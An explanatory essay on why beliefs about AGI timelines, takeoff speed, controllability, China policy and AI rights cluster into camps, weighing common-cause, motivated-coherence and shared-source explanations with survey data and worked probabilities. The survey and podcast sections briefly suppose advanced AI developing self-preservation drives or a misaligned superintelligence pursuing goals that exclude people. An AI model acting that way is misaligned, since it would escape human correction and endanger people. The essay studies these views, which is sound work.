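# Why beliefs about AGI timelines come in packages: common cause or motivated coherence

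## What does it mean that AGI timeline beliefs come in packages?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match humans at nearly all cognitive work. A person's AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and quote the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. For example, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, gives medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. They wrote the Asterisk essay with two of their best-known critics.

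The milestone in that essay was "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Other forecasts use different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) mostly forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. That could happen some time before AI can do virtually everything.

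People who disagree about when AGI will arrive also tend to disagree about many related questions, such as whether current methods are enough, how fast progress will go afterwards, and how hard AI will be to control. Here, a camp is a loose group of people who answer many such questions similarly, and a package is the set of beliefs typical of a camp. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main issue. It is puzzling that these beliefs come in packages, because when a technology will arrive and whether its makers will be able to control it seem like separate questions.

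### Two packages side by side

The short-timelines package below follows *AI 2027*, written by members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The long-timelines package follows the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who first set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are normal, so the word leaves room for very large effects.

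| Question | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Probably within a few years | Not soon; people will still beat the best AI at many jobs 50 years from now |
| Are current methods on the way there? | Yes, today's systems are its forerunners | Not by building bigger models in a lab; it would take long feedback from the real world |
| How fast will things go? | Very fast once AI automates AI research | Gradually, at the pace at which people and firms adopt new tools |
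| How hard is control? | Very hard; ordinary safeguards fail against superhuman systems | Manageable, if people keep enough points of oversight |
| What should companies and governments do? | Pause or slow frontier development, then agree a treaty | Spread AI through the economy and regulate self-improvement that runs without people |

Neither camp treats these rows as separate. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They go directly from this forecast to calling for a pause, arguing that companies are not on track to align such a system (make it reliably pursue what people want) before it starts improving itself.

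On the other side, Narayanan expects AI research to follow software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need engineers and ship only moderately faster. In this view, AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people will keep the hard-to-formalise work in between. Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck both slows progress and keeps people in control, so the same belief supports Narayanan's positions in at least two rows of the table.

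The packages are closer in some places than they look in the table. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if strong AGI did arrive within the next decade, things would not be normal at all, and both sides agree that alignment is unsolved in today's systems. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where participants from both sides tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and failed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the remaining gap well. What Williams calls the "superintelligence perspective" holds that AI will soon automate its own improvement, that vastly superhuman systems will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically soon after. The better sceptics mostly accept the direction of each claim but dispute its speed and scale.

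Long timelines also come in more than one package. Outsiders ascribe a different one to a circle of researchers around Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI. It combines long timelines, a slow takeoff (AI's abilities climb gradually over years), eventual explosive economic growth, optimism about alignment, worry about overregulation and about hawkishness towards China, and sympathy for the idea that AI systems might be sentient and deserve rights. Narayanan and Kapoor also have long timelines but expect nothing like explosive growth. Not everyone at Epoch has long timelines. According to an AI-written digest, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, two Epoch researchers disagree widely about when AI will drive substantial growth, with Ege Erdil arguing for 30 years or more. In the podcast's title, the choice is between three years and three decades.

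Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind, and in late November 2026 met Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, for a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They traced their disagreement to two questions. The first is how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI improves itself enormously on a fixed stock of computer chips. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50. The second is how AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether the fact that today's AIs seem fairly nice is much evidence about that. Patel had planned a debate, but the two agreed on more than expected, including that the United States should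 stop antagonising China.

### How tightly the beliefs hang together

Political scientists have a measure for this. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined a belief system as a set of ideas held together by "constraint". Static constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the others at a given moment. Converse's example was an American who opposes expanding Social Security: that person is probably a conservative, and probably also against nationalising industries and against steeply progressive taxes. (Dynamic constraint, which concerns what happens to the other beliefs when one of them changes, is a separate matter and needs different evidence.)

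Suppose, for example, that half of a group expects AGI by 2035 and half thinks AI will be very hard to control. If the two beliefs were unrelated, a quarter of the group would hold both. If 40 percent hold both, then 80 percent of those who expect AGI by 2035 also think control will be very hard. Someone who guessed a member's view on control from their view on timelines would be right 80 percent of the time, instead of 50.

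People who hold a strongly constrained set of beliefs can experience it as a single thought even though the beliefs are separate. Converse pointed to the Shakers, a celibate, plain-dressing religious sect that withdrew from the world much as the Amish did. The Shakers loved machinery and built a prototype of the washing machine, though a visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to shun machines.

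*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some of the little direct evidence on how much static constraint there is among beliefs about AGI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Field then drew a network linking each pair of answers whose correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

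Two viewpoints appeared in the network. In the "AI as controllable tool" view, future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. The professional groups differed as expected. On whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 out of 5 and academics 2.93. On whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40.

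The clusters exist, but they are loose. The weakest correlation counted as a link was 0.25, which means that one answer accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many respondents held views from both sides. Some 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Academics and industry staff gave the claim about self-preservation, which is characteristic of the "agent" view, nearly the same average rating as safety researchers did. The belief that some AIs may deserve moral concern, which 57 percent held, correlated with almost nothing else.

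Part of the clustering may also be an artefact of the survey's questions and sample. Someone who thinks future AIs will have no drives of their own can hardly also think they will develop a drive to preserve themselves, so some of these pairs are nearly the same question. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, who gave some of the most extreme averages. In a sample of 111, a few people who agree with one another can raise the correlations.

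More importantly for this question, Field did not ask when AGI will arrive. The survey's "timelines" are answers to when people *should* build it, from never to as fast as possible. These preferences were related to other beliefs. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, while people who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. The closest statement to a forecast was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Forty-two percent agreed, and responses to it correlated strongly with other answers. But this statement combines when AGI will arrive with whether to worry about it. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and worries about it a great deal would have to disagree, as would someone who expects it next year.

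People who break the pattern are easy to find outside the survey. Many AI developers, for example, expect AGI soon and expect it to go very well, so their views match the left-hand column of the table in the first rows but differ sharply from it in the last two.

### Three explanations

Some people who work on AI risk find the correlation itself suspicious. They worry that views spread through friendships and popular essays, because people who had each thought the questions through alone would hold more odd combinations of views. Not all of them mean this as an insult. New ideas often need what they call an intellectual scene, with a few prolific thinkers whose ideas make more sense together than apart, a wider circle that develops those ideas, some shared places to meet or post, and perhaps some paid jobs. People in a scene can work out what follows from an unusual assumption without having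 to defend it every time. The Epoch circle and the circles that favour a pause are examples.

The fact that beliefs about AGI timelines come in packages can matter even when people can defend their views in argument. A good defence is a fair test of whether a belief is justified but a poor test of where it came from, since people often learn the best arguments for a conclusion after they have adopted it. The test also assumes that the camps agree on what a good defence looks like. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, doubt that they do. They treat the two sides as worldviews and think it is hard for a person committed to one even to understand the other.

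There are three main ways to explain why the beliefs travel together.

The common-cause explanation is that one model of how AI advances, which people accept for reasons, supports the whole package. A good candidate is the software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up AI research many times over without more chips. If that can happen, AGI is probably near, progress after it will be very fast, and there will be little time to find and fix a system that has gone wrong. The common-cause explanation is right only if the model bears on each belief in the package and people hold those beliefs because of the model. If two questions are orthogonal, meaning that direct evidence on one gives no reason to answer the other either way, a shared model of AI progress can't explain why people's answers to them go together, so there must be some other cause.

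The motivated-coherence explanation is that people want their views to fit a side, an identity or a conclusion they hope for, so they adjust their separate judgments to match. Each camp has accused the other of believing what is convenient. For this explanation to be true, people must accept an argument more readily when it favours their side, or change their answer to one question because of what that answer would imply about their allegiance.

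The shared-source explanation requires no such pressure. It holds that people adopted the whole package from the same few authors or colleagues, so survey evidence on how much people in the field defer to one another is directly relevant. Converse thought most political belief systems spread this way. Very few people ever put one together, and everyone else receives it in "packages" that come to seem like natural wholes. Converse distinguished knowing *what goes with what* from knowing *why*, and observed that the first is much easier to pick up. If shared sources fully explain the correlation, then among people who had read the same things and talked to the same colleagues, knowing someone's timeline would no longer help predict that person's view on control.

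In Field's survey, 15 percent of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Reading the safety literature may have changed their minds, or people who were already worried may have sought it out. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. The short passages on AI that respondents read partway through barely changed their answers.

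These explanations can all be true at once. A few people might work out a sound model of AI progress, a larger number might take their conclusions on trust, and some of those might later defend the conclusions out of loyalty. They would all end up with the same package, and a survey would show one strong correlation with three different causes. One person's beliefs can also have different causes. For example, someone may have good reasons for linking short timelines to fast takeoff but have absorbed a view on China policy from colleagues.

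The correlation also doesn't show whether the beliefs are true. The short-timelines and long-timelines camps both have correlated beliefs, but they disagree about the date, so at least one camp is wrong about something, however consistent its beliefs are. Knowing whether a common cause or motivated coherence explains the correlation doesn't by itself settle whether the beliefs are reasonable. A person can reason carefully from a mistaken model, and a newcomer who adopts a whole package from someone with a good forecasting record may be being sensible.

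## Can one underlying model justify the whole package?

The common-cause explanation applies a general idea about correlation to beliefs. A storm often follows a fall in the barometer because a drop in air pressure causes both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the principle that if two things happen together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, then something else causes both.

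Reichenbach also worked out how such a cause should affect probabilities. Call the two things A and B, and their common cause C. A and B must each be more likely with C than without it. Once an observer knows whether C is present, learning A must not change the probability of B. In symbols, P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), where the bar means "given", and the same must hold for cases without C. C then "screens off" A from B. For example, if an observer already knows the air pressure, a barometer that reads low because its needle is stuck is not evidence of a storm.

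For AGI, A might be the belief that AGI is near, B the belief that progress after it will be very fast, and C acceptance of some model of how AI advances.

### A worked example

Suppose 60 percent of a group accept a model, M. Those who accept it hold each of several conclusions with probability 0.95, because M supports them all. Everyone else holds each conclusion with probability 0.2, for assorted reasons of their own. For any two of the conclusions, 10,000 people would divide like this:

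| | Hold both | Hold only the first | Hold only the second | Hold neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept M (6,000) | 5,415 | 285 | 285 | 15 |
| Reject M (4,000) | 160 | 640 | 640 | 2,560 |
| Everyone (10,000) | 5,575 | 925 | 925 | 2,575 |

Overall, 65 percent of people hold each conclusion. If the two were unrelated, about 4,225 people would hold both (0.65 × 0.65), but 5,575 do. The correlation is (0.5575 − 0.65²) / (0.65 × 0.35), or about 0.59. Within each row, the correlation is zero, because people who hold the first conclusion are no more likely to hold the second than people who don't. The share who hold the second is 95 percent for both groups among people who accept M, and 20 percent for both among people who reject it.

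With five such conclusions, about 46 percent of the group would hold all five and 13 percent would hold none. If the conclusions were unrelated but just as widely held, those shares would be 12 percent and 0.5 percent. So a single model can produce two recognisable camps even if nobody adjusts their beliefs to fit a side.

The model can be much less decisive than that. If people who accept M held each conclusion with probability 0.8 and people who don't held each with probability 0.3, the correlation between any two conclusions would be 0.25, the weakest that Field counted as a link in the survey of machine-learning researchers. The comparison is rough because Field used five-point scales and this example uses yes or no. But it suggests that a shared model would produce roughly this kind of loose cluster, with many exceptions, if people also had many other reasons for their views.

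Screening off works cleanly only if researchers can tell who accepts M. Suppose a survey in the original example misclassifies one person in ten. The correlation would still be about 0.40 among those recorded as accepting M and 0.32 among those recorded as rejecting it, even though M fully explains the correlation. A correlation that remains after controlling for survey answers about M is therefore weak evidence against a common cause.

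The more important caution is that the arithmetic doesn't require M to be a *reason* for anything. Every number would stay the same if "accepts M" were replaced with "reads a certain blog" or "wants to belong to a certain side". For example, Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* uses survey answers from 406 people on nine disputed claims in American politics, including claims about abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and a carbon tax. A single underlying factor, roughly where a person stands between left and right, accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the answers, yet Joshi thinks many of the claims are unrelated. To find out whether one model could *justify* a package, one has to look at what the model implies for each belief in it.

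### Two candidate models

For short timelines, the obvious candidate for M is that companies keep adding computing power and improving their algorithms at about the recent pace, AI's abilities keep rising in response, and no missing ingredient keeps them below human level.

The candidate model for long timelines is that many real-world processes stay slow however good AI gets. Experiments take time, firms reorganise slowly, and some knowledge comes only from using a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view.

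Slow steps can limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 80 of those days' work almost instantly. The project still takes 20 days, so it runs five times faster, and making AI even better at its part would barely shorten it. If AI could take over 99 days' work, the project would run 100 times faster. People who think real-world processes will stay slow expect something like the 20 days to remain, while people who expect AI to automate research from end to end expect them to shrink towards one day or zero.

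The two models are compatible, because the trend model is mainly about what AI will be able to do and the slow-world model is mainly about how quickly abilities turn into effects. A person who accepts both would expect highly capable systems in the laboratory soon and gradual change outside it. Neither standard package includes that combination, so it would help to know which of the two questions people disagree about.

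In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They disagreed about what it will be able to do. The survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails upwards, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled expert. Among staff, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own current work by then, and employed US adults expected 28 percent.

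The two groups nonetheless drew similar inferences from these forecasts. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that the strength of this link was very similar. We would expect this pattern if beliefs followed from a model. The groups start from different forecasts of AI's abilities, make much the same inference, and reach different conclusions about jobs. The similarity also counts a little against the idea that people learn such links from a small circle of writers, since most of the public has presumably never read any of them.

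The evidence is suggestive at best. A general feeling of gloom about AI could lead someone to give high answers to both questions, which would produce the same link even if nobody inferred one answer from the other. The two samples also aren't fully comparable. As PyTorchKR explains, the public could answer "don't know", which between 12 and 21 percent did depending on the question, and the researchers dropped those answers. Staff could only skip a question. Public opinion was also shifting, and when the pollster asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent.

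One of the most quoted results is not evidence of coherence, because the researchers supplied the model connecting people's answers to growth, and nobody knows whether the respondents would have made the connection themselves. The researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model and calculated the growth in US output that they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for Anthropic's staff. An economy would double in about 13 years at the first rate and in under four and a half at the second. The exercise does show how much a few different answers can change the growth forecast that the same model produces. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap, and the two groups already differ in how much time they say it saves them. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent say it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less,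 compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff.

### Where arguments about AI risk part ways

The Anthropic questions were about work and the economy. The best evidence on the more alarming parts of the package comes from what people say when they argue. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often talk about AI for hours. A version revised in September 2026 covers episodes up to March 2026.

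Their method relies mostly on language models. Two models separately read a summary of what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and extract the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compares the two results and produces a final version. Each premise is labelled as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models then pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from different people, including people who never met, and look for premises that contradict each other. Last, they classify each contradiction as a derivative if it would disappear once the two people settled some other disagreement, and as a root if it would not.

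On existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future), the corpus has 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Causal claims made up about 40 percent of the root clashes and forecasts about 26 percent, both well above their share of the premises. Current facts made up 19 percent, roughly half their share of the premises, and value judgements made up 11 percent. So here, too, people mostly agree about the present and disagree about what will happen and why.

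A comparison of two computer scientists' arguments comes close to providing the evidence that the common-cause explanation needs. Yann LeCun thinks talk of AI catastrophe is overstated and that gradual development will keep the risks manageable. Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The researchers found seven clashes between their arguments, four of which depended on the same forecast about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If the two agreed on that forecast, most of the clashes would be resolved.

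Two other fundamental disagreements would remain, though. LeCun thinks that many good AI systems spread across society could contain the harm done by a bad one, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. They also disagree about whether history is a guide, since people have usually found countermeasures to new technologies, but none of those technologies had caused human extinction.

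The totals suggest that this is typical. Koçak and colleagues counted 19,499 clashes among 7,477 pairs of arguments that had at least one, and 12,761 of those clashes were roots. That averages about 2.6 clashes and 1.7 roots per pair. If each dispute came from a single premise, each pair would have one root. The researchers also catalogued 70 causal stories that guests told about existential risk. The leading pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for people, appeared in only 14 arguments by 12 speakers.

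An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* gives a simpler account, tracing disputes about existential risk fundamentally to whether complex systems do what their designers intend or develop behaviour that nobody planned. The revised paper keeps this contrast as a summary of the two sides. The summary is helpful, but "design or emergence" covers many separate claims, and a person could accept some without the rest.

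The method has a serious limitation for studying motivated coherence. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The language models supplied these missing premises on the assumption that speakers intend their arguments to be coherent, so part of the coherence comes from the method. The researchers also note that they analyse stated reasoning, which may differ from what led a speaker to the opinion.

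Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This is encouraging, but it only tested extraction, which is easier to judge than whether one disagreement would disappear if another did. Each comparison also covers only one argument from each person, so it can't show how someone's view on existential risk relates to the same person's views on, say, China.

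### When two questions have nothing to do with each other

A model of AI progress can't connect orthogonal questions. Philosophers who study political camps define "orthogonal" in different ways, and their definitions affect which parts of the AGI package look suspicious.

Joshi calls issues orthogonal when taking a position on one doesn't commit a person to any position on the others. By this test, almost all the beliefs in the AGI package are orthogonal. For example, someone can expect AGI next year and a slow takeoff without contradiction.

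In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden argues that it is too strict to require that one belief commit a person to another. Believing that the government should pay for health care doesn't commit anyone to believing that it should pay for schools. Still, the two questions are plainly related, and it would be odd to be suspicious of someone for answering them alike.

Hedden quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who calls two beliefs logically unrelated if neither would, if true, be evidence for or against the other. This definition fits the health care case better. Hedden objects that the existence of camps can itself create evidence. If one camp is usually right, learning that it is right about abortion is some reason to think it is right about guns, even though abortion has no bearing on guns.

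Hedden therefore offers two repairs. On the first, issues are orthogonal when adopting a view on one puts no rational pressure on a person's view of the other. On the second, they are orthogonal when they are probabilistically independent given only the direct evidence, which excludes evidence about who believes what. Independence means that P(A | B) = P(A), so supposing B is true doesn't change the probability of A. Hedden doesn't choose between the two, and admits that the second needs a sharp line between direct evidence and evidence about other people's opinions, and that there may be no such line. For AGI, the line is clear enough in practice. A measurement of how fast chips improve is direct evidence, while the fact that most people worried about alignment also expect AGI soon is evidence about opinions.

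On Hedden's probabilistic version, which is the one used here, two questions can be related for someone who is unsure about M and unrelated for someone who has made up their mind. To apply the numbers from the worked example to one person instead of a group, suppose Ana is 60 percent confident in M and thinks each conclusion has a 95 percent chance of being true if M is right and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. Ana starts out 65 percent confident in each conclusion. If Ana then learns that the first is true, confidence in M should rise to about 88 percent and confidence in the second conclusion to about 86 percent. Someone already certain of M would have no reason to change their confidence in the second conclusion. So it can be rational for a person to change their mind about takeoff after a surprise about timelines, provided that the same model bears on both.

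Joshi accepts that one core belief can drive many answers. For example, a libertarian who thinks the state should provide police, courts and little else will oppose public spending on health care, unemployment insurance and housing, and will be wrong about all three if that premise is wrong. The premise explains why these views go together, so there is no need to suspect the libertarian of following a crowd. Joshi worries about questions that share no such premise, where it is hard to see how a whole side could be reliably wrong.

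A premise can also seem to unite a package when it doesn't. Hedden considers whether belief in big government explains the liberal position in the United States, and points out that banning abortion is a big-government policy that liberals oppose, so the premise implies the wrong position on one of the main issues. "AI will be a huge deal" would fail for the AGI package in a similar way, because it is compatible both with wanting to build AGI quickly and with wanting to stop.

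### Checking the links one by one

The table below applies the same kind of check to the AGI package. The ratings are judgements of how far one belief supports another on the direct evidence, regardless of what people in the camps think.

| Link | Support | What else a person has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice → short timelines | Strong | The remaining computing power and data are only a few years away |
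| Short timelines → fast takeoff | Moderate | AI can speed up AI research without waiting for more chips or slow experiments |
| Short timelines → alignment is hard | Weak | Systems built soon will be harder to align than systems built later |
| Short timelines → alignment won't be ready in time | Fairly strong | Alignment research takes years, and AI can't shorten it much |
| Fast takeoff → control is hard | Fairly strong | The worst failures first appear in very capable systems, and people can't undo them |
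| Short timelines or fast takeoff → a policy towards China | Could go either way | Whether losing a race is worse than racing, and whether each side would keep an agreement |
| Any of these → AI rights | Almost none | What gives a being moral standing, and whether AI systems have it |

The strongest link is between methods and timelines, because disagreeing about whether current methods suffice for AGI can be enough to produce very different timelines. Suppose two people agree that there is a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2032 if current methods suffice and a 5 percent chance if they don't. One is 80 percent confident that current methods suffice, so that person's overall chance of AGI by 2032 is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5, or 49 percent. The other is 20 percent confident, which gives 16 percent.

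Even so, the belief that current methods can produce AGI implies a short timeline only when combined with a premise about how much computing power they need and how fast that power will grow. Current methods might, for example, produce AGI if someone trained a system with a million times the computing power used for today's largest. If the computing power used in training grew fourfold every year, reaching that level would take ten years. If it grew by half every year, it would take 34. Two people can therefore both be sure that current methods suffice and still disagree about whether to expect AGI within their working lives.

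**Timelines and takeoff.** The software-only singularity supports both short timelines and a fast takeoff, since some of the speed-up in AI progress should come before AGI and more should come afterwards. But the link comes from this shared model, and an early AGI date on its own adds little to the case for a fast takeoff. Arguably, early AGI would even make takeoff slower. If AGI arrives soon, running it may take a large part of the world's advanced chips, so companies could run few copies until they had built more. If it arrives in 2050, there may be enough chips to run an enormous number of copies on the first day.

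The plain trend model gives less support for a fast takeoff. A trend that has held for years is a reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate, but in a fast takeoff the rate rises. Someone who expects AGI soon only because of the trend therefore needs another argument to expect a fast takeoff afterwards. This is perhaps the first place where a person might adopt the next belief in the package without noticing that the reasons have changed.

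How hard alignment is and whether anyone will solve it before AGI arrives are separate questions. Suppose learning to align AGI reliably takes 15 years of research. AGI in five years would then be very dangerous and AGI in 30 might not be, though the problem is equally hard in both cases. People who say that short timelines make alignment "harder" often mean that there will be less time for it. That inference is sound unless AI can do much of the alignment research itself.

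The date of AGI is little evidence about whether the problem will take two years or 200 to solve. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and guaranteed safety to writing the most complex software ever with no bugs and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. If he is right, the argument holds whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2128. Some of the optimists' arguments don't depend on the date either. One is that AI will lack the drives that would lead it to do harm, because people design it and natural selection doesn't.

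Short timelines could be good news for alignment, because the sooner AGI arrives, the more it will probably resemble today's systems. That should reassure people who think today's systems behave fairly well and that this will last, but not people who think the good behaviour is shallow. Kokotajlo and Erdil named this as one of the two questions behind their disagreement, and forecasting computing power won't answer it.

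**Takeoff and control.** A fast takeoff affects how hard AI is to control more directly than an early AGI date does. If abilities grow gradually, people can watch a system fail in small ways, fix it and try again, but if abilities jump, they may get only one attempt. Four of the clashes between LeCun and Yampolskiy depended on the forecast of gradual growth. The argument that a fast takeoff makes control hard also assumes that small early failures don't teach people enough about the large later ones, and that a serious failure can't be reversed.

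The slow-world model also relies heavily on this link. Narayanan's human bottleneck would give people time to notice trouble before it spread. But this inference has a gap too, because slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't slow down a system that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. Someone worried about what happens in that laboratory could agree that adoption will be slow and be no less worried.

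The same forecast can support opposite policies towards China. If AGI is near and whoever builds it first will dominate, the United States has a reason to race and to keep advanced chips from China. But if nobody knows how to control it, a race is dangerous for both countries and an agreement looks better. To choose between these policies, a person has to add beliefs about what the Chinese government would do, whether either country could detect cheating, and whether losing the race would be worse than losing control of AGI. None of these beliefs comes from a model of AI progress. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree about China despite their very different forecasts.

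Support for a pause in AI development fits the short-timelines package more closely, because extra time is valuable if takeoff is fast and AI is hard to control. But someone who accepts both claims might still oppose a pause because they think only careful companies would observe it.

**AI rights.** Whether an AI system can suffer, and what people would owe it if it could, are questions about minds and morals. A model of AI progress affects only how urgent they are. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs a living body will deny rights to AI in both 2027 and 2060. That may be why the belief about AI rights was separate from the others in Field's survey.

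An argument about AI companions in the podcast study is similar. Eugenia Kuyda thinks they can reduce loneliness, while the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers human contact. They disagree about whether benefits from an artificial partner count as what people want from a relationship, not about the measured benefits. Better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle that disagreement either.

### How far one model reaches

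A single model of AI progress can link a view about current methods to a date for AGI. If the model includes AI speeding up its own research, it can also imply a fast takeoff, and therefore little time to correct mistakes. Those beliefs make up a substantial part of the package, and holding them together isn't necessarily a sign of motivated reasoning. But the model doesn't settle how difficult alignment is, which also depends on how AI systems form goals and whether failures are recoverable. It is even less relevant to beliefs about China, and almost irrelevant to beliefs about AI rights.

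This suggests that if one model alone produced the correlations, they should be weaker for beliefs that depend less on it. We can add to the worked example a view on China that depends mostly on other premises, held by 40 percent of the people who accept M and 20 percent of the rest. Its correlation with short timelines would be about 0.16, compared with 0.59 between short timelines and fast takeoff. If members of a camp agreed about China as closely as they agreed about takeoff, something besides M would be needed to explain it.

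That explanation could still consist of reasons for holding the views. Someone could think carefully and come to a broadly liberal outlook, distrusting state power and extending moral concern widely. That outlook might support all the views on regulation, China and AI rights that outsiders attribute to the Epoch circle. But it has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, so it can't explain why those views should go with long timelines.

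## What are the chances of being right on every disputed question?

When someone agrees with an AGI camp about everything, a single model supports some of their beliefs but not others, such as a policy towards China or a view on AI rights. Being right about takeoff makes them little more likely to be right about China. Philosophers who study political parties have asked how confident anyone should be in a whole set of beliefs like this, and some think belonging to a camp is itself a reason for doubt.

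### The case against the partisan

Huemer, in *Why people are irrational about politics*, asks why political disagreement is so widespread, strong and persistent. Huemer's answer is that most people are irrational about politics, and not that the questions are especially hard or the evidence too thin. Part of the case is that people fall into two camps, and Joshi develops this part into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

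1. People's answers to many orthogonal political questions fall into two clusters.
2. Someone who is justified in accepting everything in one cluster must think that its members are reliable on the disputed questions.
3. The two clusters give opposite answers, so the members of the other one must be anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than guessing would be.
4. No realistic way of forming beliefs would make a large group anti-reliable on many unrelated questions.
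5. So it is unlikely that either side is right throughout, and partisans should moderate their views.

Joshi's diagnosis is milder than Huemer's. Liberals and conservatives have different friends and read different news, so partisans may be reasoning well from one-sided evidence.

The evidence for the clusters comes from Simon Cullen's survey on nine political claims, mentioned earlier. The largest underlying factor accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the answers. If the answers were unrelated, it would account for a little over 11 percent. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.441 with the belief that police unfairly target African Americans, and support for a carbon tax correlated at 0.381 with support for same-sex marriage. For comparison, Joshi notes that the correlation between height and weight among male college students is about 0.4.

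Even with correlations of this size, many people mix the two sides' views, and the argument doesn't apply to them. It applies most strongly to people who confidently hold every view on one side. Education doesn't seem to protect against this. Joshi cites work by Weeden and Kurzban, who found that Americans' views on race and economics go together but are less closely tied to their views on religious issues such as abortion. The exception was white Americans in the top fifth for "human capital" (roughly, education and skills), whose views on all these issues increasingly line up.

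Joshi explains anti-reliability by imagining that the general public takes a hard physics test with two possible answers to each question. Physicists will mostly agree with one another because they know most of the answers. Everyone else will guess, get about half the questions right and disagree about which half. A person guessing on nine questions has a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong, so ignorance alone would not produce a second large group that got everything wrong. In a passage that Hedden quotes, Huemer similarly argues that people who are bad at finding the truth should have beliefs that are unrelated to it, and that it is implausible that many people are "in general drawn toward falsity".

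*Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann's survey of mathematical results about group judgement, gives another reason to expect anti-reliability to be rare. People who discover that they are usually wrong can become usually right by reversing all their answers. But they can only discover this by finding out what the right answers were. Nobody yet knows how fast takeoff will be or whether people will be able to control a superintelligence, so an AGI camp could be wrong about both for years without noticing.

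One mistake can easily make someone wrong about many things. Joshi imagines an engineer designing a spaceship to land on the moon who thinks that gravity there is 2.62 metres per second squared, when it is actually 1.62. Everything the engineer calculates from this number will be wrong in a predictable direction. For example, the engineer will think the craft needs 62 percent more thrust to hover than it does. These errors all come from one premise, as the libertarian's views on public spending do.

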